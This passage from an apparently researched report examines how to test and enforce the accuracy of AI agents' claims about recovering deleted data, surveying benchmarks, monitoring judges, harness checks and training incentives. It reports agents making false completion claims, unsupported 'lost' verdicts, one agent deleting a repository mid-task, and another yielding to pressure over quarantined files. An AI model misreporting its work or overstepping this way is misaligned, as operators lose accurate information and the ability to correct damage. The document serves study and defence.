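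Those trials did not vary the time available, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did. It asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but about 7% of the time its wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made their errors larger when they were misled. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure increases reliance, so the effect on an operator is uncertain.

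The timing of advice may also matter. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises earlier experiments and suggests that people under time pressure tend to stay close to whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own decision. An operator could spend two minutes listing where a copy might be before asking the agent, so that a quick "impossible" has less influence. However, in one experiment people decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice first.

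High stakes may not make people more sceptical of the advice they get. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) tended to defer to wrong advice more often when more depended on the decision, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### Tests of agents in incident response

Researchers have also begun to test agents on technical incidents, but none of the tests described here measured advice about whether lost data could be recovered. In the 3,000 trials of *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents had an hour to repair faults in working applications. Software then checked whether the service recovered under continuing traffic, whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault, and whether protected data were intact. The best configuration passed 64% of the time.

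On tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 trials. They declared the work complete in 549 of these, though only 15 of the 595 passed. A false claim that a repair is complete could do similar harm to a false claim about whether data can be recovered, because an operator who reads that the fault is fixed may stop investigating.

Fu and colleagues compare their test with twelve others. The comparison covers features such as whether a test grades the diagnosis or checks for collateral damage, but it has no category for what agents tell people about recovery. One of the twelve, Cloud-OpsBench, examines the evidence behind a diagnosis. They report that agents in that test named the root cause with 76% accuracy but scored only 38% for the completeness of their evidence. If agents answer questions about backups in the same way, many of their correct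 answers will be unsupported.

Two other tests are more relevant. *UndoBench* (2026) uses 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios to measure an agent's skill at ordinary tasks separately from its ability to repair a system after something goes wrong. *Harness-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated PostgreSQL incident in which the agent must choose a valid backup from the correct branch of the database's history, pick the right point in time to restore to, and build the recovered database without touching the live one.

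An agent that completes the PostgreSQL task has good evidence that the data are recoverable. But the task presumably always includes a valid backup, so it doesn't test whether the agent would report that a backup was missing. It also doesn't test what the agent would tell an operator who asked about recovery before the agent had checked.

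## How accuracy can be measured

No published benchmark appears to score recoverability claims directly, at least among research preprints. Recovery itself has had little study. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent memory and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

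The closest existing test is *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, which compared agents' final reports with the damage a program had measured. The agents, all small open-weight models, caused damage in 739 of the main trials. In 123 of these they left no report, nearly always because they had used up their 15 turns. The scoring program flagged 49 of the 616 written reports for missing or denying the damage, but the researchers read those 49 and found that 23 were accurate. At least 26 of the written reports, about 4%, were therefore wrong, and there may be more among those nobody reread. Nobody asked these agents whether the data could be restored, so an agent that wrote "I dropped the orders table" passed whether or not it knew of a backup.

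Larger studies have tested whether agents are right when they report that a task is complete. Many of the methods can also be used to test claims about whether lost data can be recovered, but the error rates don't apply, because those claims are often about copies the agent has never seen rather than about its own work.

### False success in customer service and personal apps

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false success in the records of two existing benchmarks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program plays the customer, the agent uses tools to change bookings or orders, and the benchmark's software checks whether the system is in the right final state. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, and 1,730 of those runs had failed.

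Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for set phrases. Messages with a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as false successes, and those with a phrase such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counted as honest failures. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. The search found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human labels matched its results on 91.5% of a sample of 200 unambiguous cases.

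| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so false successes made up only about 6% of all runs.

False success may have been so rare in the telecoms domain because the simulated customer can check the system independently. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes, and that domain differs from the rest in other ways too.

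False successes made up 13% of failures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, between 30% and 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking explained why the action should have worked and then said that it had, without checking the state of the database. Its reasoning in these cases averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models. Long reasoning before an agent says that a backup is intact is therefore not evidence that the agent checked the backup.

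The phrase search could inflate these figures because it does not test whether the action named in the message took place. For example, an agent that cancelled the right flight but refunded the wrong amount would fail the task, and its true statement that "your flight has been successfully cancelled" could count as a false success.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this problem. Agents do chores in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani compared that record with the benchmark's own tests. Of the 1,879 runs that failed the tests and had a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were recorded as "success". The models were much older, however, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The figure also excludes two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" every time they finished.

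The appendix shows that those two designs together recorded "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success reports were false. All 454 of their "fail" reports were correct. It would still be risky to rely on an agent's bad news after a deletion. An agent that reports its own failure usually has an error message or an unfinished step to go on, but the Replit agent had no comparable evidence when it said that a rollback was impossible.

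### Language-model judges and simple detectors

Companies often monitor agents by giving the transcript to another language model, called a judge, and asking whether the agent completed the task. Advani compared judges with much simpler programs using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

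On tau2-bench, Advani tried five judges with five kinds of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, when it did not see the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions a correct agent would take. The judges tended to rate honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, although both had failed, which suggests that confident wording swayed them.

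The simple detectors gave weights to words and pairs of words in the transcript, based on labelled examples. They scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from those examples. One took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. But the detectors depended heavily on each domain's vocabulary. A detector built on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70.

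Two of Advani's other comparisons are weaker than they look. In the first, a person who reviewed the 10% of runs rated most suspicious would find 72% of false successes with the detector and only 13% with the best judge. Going by the published figures, false successes made up about 7% of the runs used for the detector but nearly half of those used for the judge. When nearly half of all runs are false successes, reviewing a tenth of the runs can find only about a fifth of them, however good the judge is. The detector was still better, because half of the runs it flagged were false successes, seven times the rate in its sample, while false successes were only slightly more common among the judge's flagged runs than in its sample as a whole.

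In the second comparison, on AppWorld, the detector scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. The judges saw only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures, and had to say whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score about 0.5. The detector's test sets add up to exactly the 1,879 failed runs, so it was predicting whether the agent had recorded "success" or "fail", which was already in the database. The evidence against judges therefore comes mainly from tau2-bench, where the judges were older models.

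A detector of this kind would probably do badly on recoverability claims, because their wording is little evidence of whether the data can be recovered. "There is a copy from 02:00" reads the same whether the copy is intact or empty. Advani likewise recommends checking the system's state directly when the stakes are high.

### Completion claims without another look

Current models also claim success too readily. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 30 simulated robot tasks, such as building a toy house from a picture. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, with GPT-6 Astra. Each agent tried each task with each of 13 ways of controlling the robot. The agent had to decide when it had finished. Software scored the outcome separately and did not show the agent the score.

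| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed attempts that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims made without another look (23 tasks) | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a new judge caught (23 tasks) | 70.2% | 80.9% |

The second and third rows count the same false claims but divide them by different totals. About a quarter of Claude Code's completion claims were false, but it claimed success in more than 80% of its failures. Studies of false success can seem more or less alarming depending on which figure they report first.

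The agents often had the evidence they needed, because the harness sent new camera images after every reply that moved an arm. In one attempt, Codex had to use a knight to capture a king on a chessboard. It reported placing the knight on the king's square, "lying sideways", and declared the task complete, but the last image showed the knight near the edge of the board.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra in a new session. The researchers gave it the instructions, a hint and the last camera images, but not the agent's account of what it had done. It accepted more than 95% of the true completions, so it was not simply rejecting everything. It would probably have done worse on the full set of tasks, because the researchers left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image and one that neither agent had solved.

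These results are much better than those Advani got from judges. Bai and colleagues used a newer model and showed it the outcome instead of a conversation, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. A similar judge for recoverability claims could assess what the backup listing or restore log supports, without seeing the agent's answer.

Bai and colleagues also tried telling the agent whenever the robot failed to grasp or place an object. The agent then claimed completion in 81.2% of failed attempts, down from 87.5% without this feedback. Each group had only 16 failed attempts, so the difference is a single attempt.

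### Progress reports during a task

Operators usually ask about lost data in the middle of an incident, when only some steps are done. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and Wu tested whether agents can report accurately at such moments. They told agents on tau2-bench to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, meaning that the agent still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the system and reading its state.

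Of the eleven models that completed the full set of telecoms tasks, four added the tag to at most about 10% of their messages. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 did report, and were right at least 90% of the time before they acted and about 88% of the time after they finished, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between.

Most of these mid-task errors made the work look less advanced than it was. Among the five models that did worst in mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest marked the task complete too early. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in mid-task but only 48% of the time once the work was complete, when its wrong tags described finished work as unfinished. Agents can therefore understate progress as well as overstate it, and a test that counts only overstatements would miss many errors.

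GPT-6 Astra's results also depended on how the researchers read its messages. It put its tags inside a wrapper of computer-readable text, which the strict scoring program rejected, so its official score was zero at every stage. The figures above come from a second count with the wrapper removed. Similarly, a scorer that searches for the exact words "cannot be restored" could miss recoverability claims that are worded differently.

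The researchers also built StageIF, a controlled test with twelve scripted scenarios, so they knew the correct tag before the model answered. In one experiment, they removed a tool that the agent needed for the last step and told it that another system was responsible for that step. The task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Wang and colleagues made both changes together, so the rise cannot be attributed to either one alone. Something similar could happen when an agent hands a restore to the provider's support staff, and a direct test should include that case.

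### Pairs of systems that look alike

A direct test needs cases in which researchers know whether the data can be restored. Researchers can create these cases by building pairs of systems in which only one system has a usable copy of the deleted data. Both systems have the same shop database, instructions and deletion, and the text in the agent's context is identical when the operator asks what can be restored.

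| With a usable copy | Without one | How the agent can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Last night's file holds the orders | A file with the same name is empty | Read the file's size |
| The file loads | A file of the same size is damaged | Restore it to a separate place |
| The provider holds an off-site copy | The provider holds none | Ask the provider |
| The provider holds a copy but nobody there replies | The provider holds none and nobody replies | It can't |

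An agent that answers without looking will give much the same answers in both halves of a pair.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, used a similar design for a different question. They gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when either one or two reservations matched the name. With two matches, 36 older agents went ahead in 54% of runs when the search displayed one reservation and gave the total as two, and in 20% when it displayed both. The newest Claude and GPT models never went ahead in either case. A backup tool that displays one snapshot and gives the total as three could mislead some agents in the same way, so the test should vary how much each listing shows.

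Zhao and colleagues also prove a result that applies to the last row of the table. Suppose data can be recovered in only one of two systems, but nothing the agent is allowed to read differs between them. Until it asks somebody, the agent must behave the same way in both, on average, so any confident answer it gives is a guess, even if it is correct. If it says "lost" with probability *l*, "recoverable" with probability *r* and "I don't know" with probability *u*, these add up to 1. Its rate of false reports of loss is *l* and its rate of false assurances is *r*, so the two error rates add up to 1 − *u*. The agent can therefore reduce one error without increasing the other only by saying "I don't know" more often.

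### Scoring against an actual restore

To check an agent's answer, researchers try to restore the data themselves and count what they recover. They should work on a copy of the system saved at the moment of the answer, because the agent may change something afterwards and some copies of the lost data expire. In the database experiment, the program ClickHouse by default allowed a deleted table to be restored within 480 seconds of its deletion. The researchers ran their restores within seconds of each mistake and reversed the loss in 50 of 83 ClickHouse trials (about 60%). If they had waited ten minutes, they would have reversed fewer losses, and an agent's answer that was true at first could have become false.

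Trying to restore the data is a much better way to check an agent's answer than consulting published labels of how reversible a tool's actions are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated how reversible the actions of 536 agent tools are. Their draft ratings differed from the tools' own annotations for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two. Their experiments with files, databases and browsers also showed that recovery depends on what somebody saved before the action and what changed afterwards, which a tool's label can't include.

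Four rates would describe most of what an operator needs to know about an agent.

- The rate of false reports of loss is the share of recoverable cases that the agent calls lost.
- The rate of false assurances is the share of unrecoverable cases that it calls recoverable.
- The rate of unsupported claims is the share of definite answers given when no tool result or document in the session bears on the question.
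- The abstention rate is the share of all cases in which it answers that it doesn't know.

Researchers should report the abstention rate separately for pairs that the agent could have told apart with a permitted check. Otherwise, an agent that always says "I don't know" would look perfect on the first three rates. They should count missing answers separately, since many agents in the database experiment ran out of turns before they reported anything. If a copy holds only some of the lost orders, the orders it holds and the orders it lacks should be scored separately. People should read at least a sample of the answers, because automatic scoring of free text went wrong in several of these studies.

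### What to vary

The most important thing to vary is probably whether the agent can see the copy, and the rows of the table above already vary this. Researchers can also vary whether the agent or a colleague ran the delete command, which would help distinguish deception from confabulation.

The operator's manner can affect what agents report. False accusations led many agents to confess to faults in correct work, so a test should alternate a neutral "What can we restore?" with an angry message. The operator should also ask twice. In one run in the study by Mao and colleagues, an agent at first refused to release two quarantined files without proper verification, but gave in when the operator pressed again.

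Tests should vary the operator's claims separately from the operator's tone. Zhao and colleagues found that a user's false statement could make agents either more careful or less careful. When users wrongly said that a record such as a folder was empty, and the search result showed one item in it, agents went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about it. When users wrongly said that there was only one matching record, agents went ahead in 78% of runs instead of 65%. The question "We had no backups, did we?" might therefore prompt an agent either to check or to agree.

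The copy, its visibility, the person responsible and the tone each have two settings, which makes 16 combinations. Testing twenty different scenarios in each would take 320 runs per model. Repeating the same scenario is less useful than adding new ones. In the database experiment, three repeats of a task gave the same result on permanent loss at least 94% of the time, so they provided little more information than a single run.

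### From test results to real deletions

Suppose that such a test has 100 recoverable and 100 unrecoverable cases, with these invented results.

| | "Lost" | "Recoverable" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recoverable cases | 30 | 55 | 15 |
| 100 unrecoverable cases | 70 | 10 | 20 |

The agent's rate of false reports of loss is 30%, and its rate of false assurances is 10%. It said "lost" 100 times and was right 70 times, so an operator might expect the agent to be right 70% of the time when it says "lost" in practice.

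If an agent misjudges 30% of recoverable deletions and 30% of unrecoverable ones, it is right 70% of the time when it says data is lost, but only if half of all deletions are unrecoverable, as in the test. If 90% of real deletions were recoverable, then out of 1,000 deletions the agent would wrongly call 270 of the 900 recoverable ones lost and correctly call 70 of the 100 unrecoverable ones lost. It would be right in only 70 of its 340 reports of loss, or about 21%, even though it judged each kind of deletion as accurately as it did in the test.

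The share of "lost" answers that are right is *t*(1 − *b*) / (*t*(1 − *b*) + *fb*), where *b* is the share of deletions that are recoverable, *t* is the share of unrecoverable deletions that the agent calls lost, and *f* is the share of recoverable deletions that it calls lost.

The same change makes the agent's "recoverable" answers more reliable. In the test, they were right 55 times out of 65, or 85%. Among the 1,000 deletions, they would be right 495 times out of 505, or 98%. If only 10% of deletions were recoverable, "lost" would be right about 95% of the time, but "recoverable" only 38%.

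If 90% of deletions are recoverable, this agent's rate of false reports of loss would have to fall from 30% to below 0.9% for its reports of loss to be right nine times out of ten. A small test could not show a rate that low. With 100 recoverable cases, a measured rate of 30% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.9%, researchers would need about 350 independent recoverable cases with no false reports of loss.

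Nobody has published the share of real deletions that are recoverable, and it must differ greatly between systems. In the database experiment, agents with the standard settings and no extra backup destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials on the database program Cassandra, whose automatic snapshots made all of those losses reversible. On PostgreSQL, agents destroyed protected rows in 59 of 432 trials, and none of the losses were reversible. An agent that said the data was permanently lost would therefore be wrong in the Cassandra cases and right in the PostgreSQL ones.

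A company could estimate how accurate its own agents are by trying to restore the data from a random sample of deletions, whatever the agent said about them. The sample has to include deletions that the agent called permanent, because people normally don't try to restore that data.

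## How software around the agent can require evidence for the claim

Every message to the operator passes through the harness, so the harness can hold back a claim about recovery until there is evidence for it. The people who build or run the agent can arrange this in several ways. The easiest is to instruct the agent to check before answering, but this guarantees the least. Requiring a report with fixed fields is stricter, and having a program compare that report with the log of tool calls is stricter still. The strongest measure is to have software restore the copy and inspect its contents.

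### Telling the agent to check

An instruction could tell the agent to list the copies before it says whether data can be restored. If the agent obeys, it will have a tool result in its context when it answers. This would prevent claims made without looking, as the Replit agent's seems to have been. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of tools that fail silently, similarly told agents never to report a step as completed unless they had called the tool and received its result. Both groups in the comparison got this rule, so the study doesn't show how much it helped.

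Developers often put such rules in a context file, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 2,053 instructions from these files with the code changes that agents then made in real projects. Agents followed 54% of the instructions every time the instructions applied, and never followed another 37%. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, so many of these results rest on little evidence. But among instructions that applied to at least five changes, agents still either always or never followed 86%. If an agent has failed a few times to follow a rule about checking backups, repeating the rule may not help much.

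The researchers could not assess instructions such as "run the linter", because running a linter (a program that looks for faults in code) leaves no trace in the finished files. Listing the backups also leaves no trace there, so checking whether the agent did it requires the tool log.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested how an instruction to verify affects the share of programming tasks agents solve, using seven models and two sets of tasks. Putting the instruction in the system prompt raised the share by 3.3 percentage points on one set and 3.9 on the other. Putting the same text in the user's message raised the share by 1.2 points on the first set and lowered it by 1.1 on the second. These figures measure solved tasks, not truthful reports, but they suggest that telling an agent to check changes what it does only modestly and unevenly.

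The instruction can also cause damage. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, lost a component it needed for the task, and failed the task. Without the instruction, the same model passed. An agent that has just deleted a table and is told to verify the backup should therefore have read-only access.

### A report with fixed fields

The harness can also require the agent to answer in a set form. Suppose the shop's agent deleted the orders table at 15:00 on 6 October. By 15:30 it has listed the backups and opened the newest one, and it sends this report.

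| Field | Orders placed up to 01:58 | Orders placed later |
|---|---|---|
| Data affected | Every row up to that time | Every row from then until 15:00 |
| Copy found | Nightly backup file, 2 GB | None |
| Time and coverage | Finished at 02:00; lacks later changes, such as cancellations | None |
| Query that found it | Backup listing for the shop's database, 15:22; file opened, 15:26 | The same listing found nothing |
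| Expiry | 02:00 on 13 October, from the backup settings | Unknown |
| Not checked | Whether the file loads | Copies held by the provider, payment records, confirmation emails |
| Verdict | Unknown; restore test running | Unknown |

The harness in this example accepts "recoverable" only after a successful restore test. It accepts "lost" only after a search of every place on a list the shop made in advance, including the provider's own storage. Both verdicts are therefore still "unknown", but the other fields show how the two cases differ. The earlier orders are probably safe, and the test will soon show whether they can be restored. The later ones may depend on a copy held by the provider, with an unknown expiry, so the operator should contact the provider first.

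The evidence at 15:30 supports a report like this: "I deleted the orders table at 15:00. Last night's backup contains orders up to 01:58, but I haven't tested whether it loads. I have found no copy of later orders, and nobody has asked the provider yet." Without the form, the agent might have written "The data are gone forever." If it had not looked for copies, it could say only "I deleted the orders table at 15:00. I haven't looked for copies, so I don't know whether we can restore it."

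The form prevents the agent from giving one verdict for data in different states and from leaving out what it did not check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined thousands of real programming sessions and found that agents' final reports mentioned only about one in eleven of the actions they had taken. A summary need not list every action, but after a deletion the operator needs to know whether the agent searched the second storage account.

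A model can still fill the fields with invented details. For example, it may guess seven days for an empty "expiry" field because many services keep data that long. The form must therefore accept "unknown", and the harness should copy times, sizes and commands from the log instead of letting the model type them.

An agent may also omit the form. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, asked models to label the source of each factual claim in a set format. Claude complied in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. A harness can return a message that lacks the form, but it can't do the same when an agent ignores an instruction whose effect the harness can't detect.

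### Tools that return the facts

An agent can fill in the expiry field correctly only if it can find the date. The best time to supply the date is when the deletion happens. A delete command that now returns only "deleted" could return "Table deleted. You can restore it until 15:00 on 8 October with this command. The deletion did not affect your backups." The agent would then have the answer in its context before anyone asked.

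Such a message can also be more specific than documentation. When Railway let customers undo deletions made in the dashboard but not those made through the API, someone reading the general rule could easily misapply it. The software that carries out the deletion can identify which kind it is and return the deadline that applies.

A separate read-only query for recovery options would help when a colleague deleted the data or the harness no longer has the original output. The agent would supply the identifier of the deleted table or volume, and the provider would return the copies it is willing to restore, with their times and expiry dates, including any copies the customer's dashboard does not show. The reply should distinguish "no copy exists", "your account may not see this" and "ask support", since all three can look like an empty list. It should also come from records that the deletion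 doesn't erase, or it will be as misleading as the interface PocketOS saw.

When tools can't supply these facts, the harness can put the product's documentation in the context, much as Replit forced its agent to search the documentation. This would help an agent that doesn't know a feature exists. The agent should give the date or version of any page it cites, because Replit and Railway have both published pages that appear to conflict.

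Tool results can carry warnings too. When the interface in *Outcome Monitors* detects that a result breaks a rule, it keeps the raw result and attaches a record of the expected and observed outcomes. If a backup command finished normally but produced an empty file, the record could read "expected size: above zero; observed size: zero".

All this assumes that the system has some way to undo the damage, and research systems seldom offer one. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. The survey treats 27 as an estimate that could be off by several works. In a check on part of the collection, one or both coders marked 19 works as having rollback, but they agreed on only 11.

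The count also combines three kinds of rollback: reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a workflow that stopped halfway, and undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. Only the third would bring back the shop's orders, and the survey reports that it is rarer than the total suggests. But the 435 works include benchmarks, surveys and foundational papers, many of which didn't need a rollback mechanism, so the share among actual systems may be higher than 6%. The count also doesn't cover commercial hosting, where undo features are common.

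The imbalance is still large, since 269 of the same works deal with retrieving stored information. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise found little evidence on repairing the later effects of bad information that an agent has stored.

### Comparing the claim with the log

A form makes claims easier to check, but a person or program still has to check them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 claims from agents' reports with the logs by hand and found no supporting action for 63. They chose the claims to cover each category of verdict that a model had given earlier, so 63 out of 99 is not an error rate. One agent reported "All tests pass" when its commands had only searched the test files. An agent could similarly report "The backup is intact" after reading only the backup's name.

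The model accepted 66 of the 99 claims as supported, while the person accepted 36. Language-model judges can be unreliable, so an ordinary program should do as much of the checking as possible.

To check a recoverability claim, the program compares the completed form with the tool log. For each field, it finds the log entry and checks that the call ran and succeeded, and that the time and size in the result match those in the form. If everything matches, it releases the report. Otherwise, it returns the report to the agent with the mismatch noted, or changes the verdict to "unknown". This catches invented checks, misread dates and reports of a backup that the agent tried but failed to make.

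In *Epistemic Guard* (2026), software outside the agent's process creates a signed receipt for each tool call. It distinguishes calls that never ran from calls that ran and failed. Before a reply reaches the user, any claim to have changed something must match a receipt from the current turn. If the shop's agent said an hour later "I saved a copy at 14:50", there would be no receipt from the current turn, and the agent would have to look again. Claims about recovery need a separate rule, because a rule that covers only claimed changes would let "no backup exists" through.

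The program may also need to read log entries that the agent doesn't cite. According to *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a program can use the cited entries to confirm that an agent called a tool, but it must check every recorded call to confirm that the agent never called it. This matters for the "not checked" field, because an agent could hide a failed search by not citing it.

Basu tested such comparisons on 1,800 scripted answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The program caught 94% of references to tool calls that had never run, 88% of wrong counts and 91% of false statements that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. Basu acknowledges that real mistakes may be subtler than planted ones.

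The 91% figure is less reassuring for lost data than it seems, because the program checks a "nothing found" claim by counting the results the tool returned. If a deletion has cleared the backup list, the tool returns zero results, and the claim passes even if the provider still has a copy. The program must therefore reject both "there are no backups" and a "lost" verdict when an empty list is the only evidence.

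The log may be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and records three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. A person may have used the same account, so whether the agent sent the fourth email is "undecidable". Similarly, a log that shows one delete request cannot prove that there were no others.

### Keeping failures in the agent's history

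Harnesses shorten and sometimes repair the history in an agent's context, so that history can be wrong even when the log outside the agent is accurate. For example, a summary might record the shop's failed 14:50 backup as "backup done" when the backup file on disk is empty.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested edits of this kind. They stopped agents at 319 points in a planning task, each just after the agent had saved a wrong value. They then changed only the history and let another model continue from the same system state. A note that identified the error and gave the right value raised the share of upcoming entries the model got right to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. When they rewrote the history as if the agent had saved the right value, while the system still held the wrong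 one, the share fell to 44%, from 50% with the history unedited. Both edits showed the model the right value, but it helped only when the history also identified the error.

In a second experiment, they varied both the message that followed a database change and whether the change had really happened.

| | Message: it succeeded | Message: it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The change had happened | 49% of tasks completed | 38% |
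| The change had not happened | 28% | 45% |

In tasks where the change added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. An agent that mistakes a successful restore for a failed one might run it again and overwrite orders that customers placed after the first restore.

Pakhomov and colleagues did not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the honest note supplied the answer as well as the truth about the error, and the success and failure messages differed in content as well as accuracy. They also did not test automatic summaries or ask any model about lost data. Their results are still a good reason to design a harness that leaves a failed backup in the history and adds a note beside it, such as "The 14:50 backup failed, and its file is empty."

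### A restore test outside the model

A restore test checks whether the copy works, whereas the checks described so far compare text with other text. The harness can run this test automatically when the agent names a copy in its form, using a fixed script that the model cannot edit.

The script needs the copy's identifier, a separate place to load it, and information about what it should contain, such as the number of orders at the last count. It returns whether the copy loaded, how long that took, how many rows the copy has and the time of the newest one. In the shop's case, the script reports at 15:55 that the copy loaded in 25 minutes and contains 41,200 orders, the last from 01:58. The harness then changes the verdict in the first column of the form from "unknown" to "recoverable" and leaves the second column unchanged.

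Testing the copy with a script is the best protection against a false claim that data can be recovered, because an empty, damaged or outdated copy will usually fail the test. It protects much less against a false claim that data is lost, since the script can test only copies that somebody has found. A failed test doesn't prove loss either, because the script may use the wrong version of the database program or run out of disk space even though the copy is good.

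The test also takes time, which could be most of a day for a large database. The operator should get the form immediately, with the verdict still unknown, and the test result when it is ready. Whoever writes the script has to make sure that restoring one copy doesn't remove another. That risk is another reason not to leave the restore to an agent working under pressure.

### Does the check only move the error?

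A program can confirm that a query ran, but the query may have been the wrong one. If the agent lists the backups of the test database, finds none, and reports that accurately, every receipt for its queries will be valid and the operator will still be misled.

Pakhomov and colleagues report a similar gap. In 393 of 1,074 runs in which an agent declared its task done, it left a wrong value in the system, and its own receipt accurately recorded that value as saved.

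A program can detect some wrong searches by comparing them with the log of the deletion, which records the time, the account, the region and the identifier of the lost table or volume. It can reject a search that covered a different database or ran before the deletion. It cannot discover copies kept elsewhere, such as a weekly export that a shop sends to its accountant, so somebody has to add those to the list of places to search.

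The objection is right that these checks only move the error, but they move it to where people can more easily find and correct it. Without them, the agent decides where to look during each incident, and nobody reviews the decision. The checks instead use a list that a person writes once, when there is no incident, and that colleagues can correct and test. For example, the shop could create a dummy table each month, back it up, delete it, and see whether the recovery query still finds the copy. If the query finds the copy in only six tests out of ten, an empty result is weak evidence that no copy exists. A monthly test like this could have exposed an interface that stops showing backups after a deletion.

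The checking programs need tests too, especially if a model wrote them. Voria and colleagues had a model write scripts to judge whether agents followed instructions, and accepted a script only if it passed at least two sample cases and another script agreed with it. They read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 did what they were supposed to. Many of the faulty ones treated an example from the instruction, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A backup check with the same fault might accept only files with last month's name.

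A second model can look for places the list has missed. Zhang and colleagues gave a reviewing model a fresh session in which it could run its own checks but not change the work, and the first agent then made corrections. Depending on the design, this raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 3.9 to 6.6 on the other, and cost at most 25% more. Such a reviewer might notice that the agent had searched the wrong database. But if both models depend on a list that the deletion has cleared, neither will find anything. A "lost" verdict should therefore always name the places searched, so that someone who knows of another can still look there.

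## Whether agents can be trained to claim only what they have evidence for

The harness can stop an unsupported claim from reaching the operator, but the model may write another in the next incident. Training could make such claims rarer, depending on what it rewards.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour by showing it examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

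### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models encourage guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under such grading, "I don't know" is never the best answer, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave it no credit. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

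A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. An agent looking at an empty backup listing has the same incentive.

Pretraining also contributes to false claims. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on error-free text is prone to errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the text, they expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of them wrong. The shop's backup schedule presumably appears nowhere in the training text, so the model has to look it up or guess.

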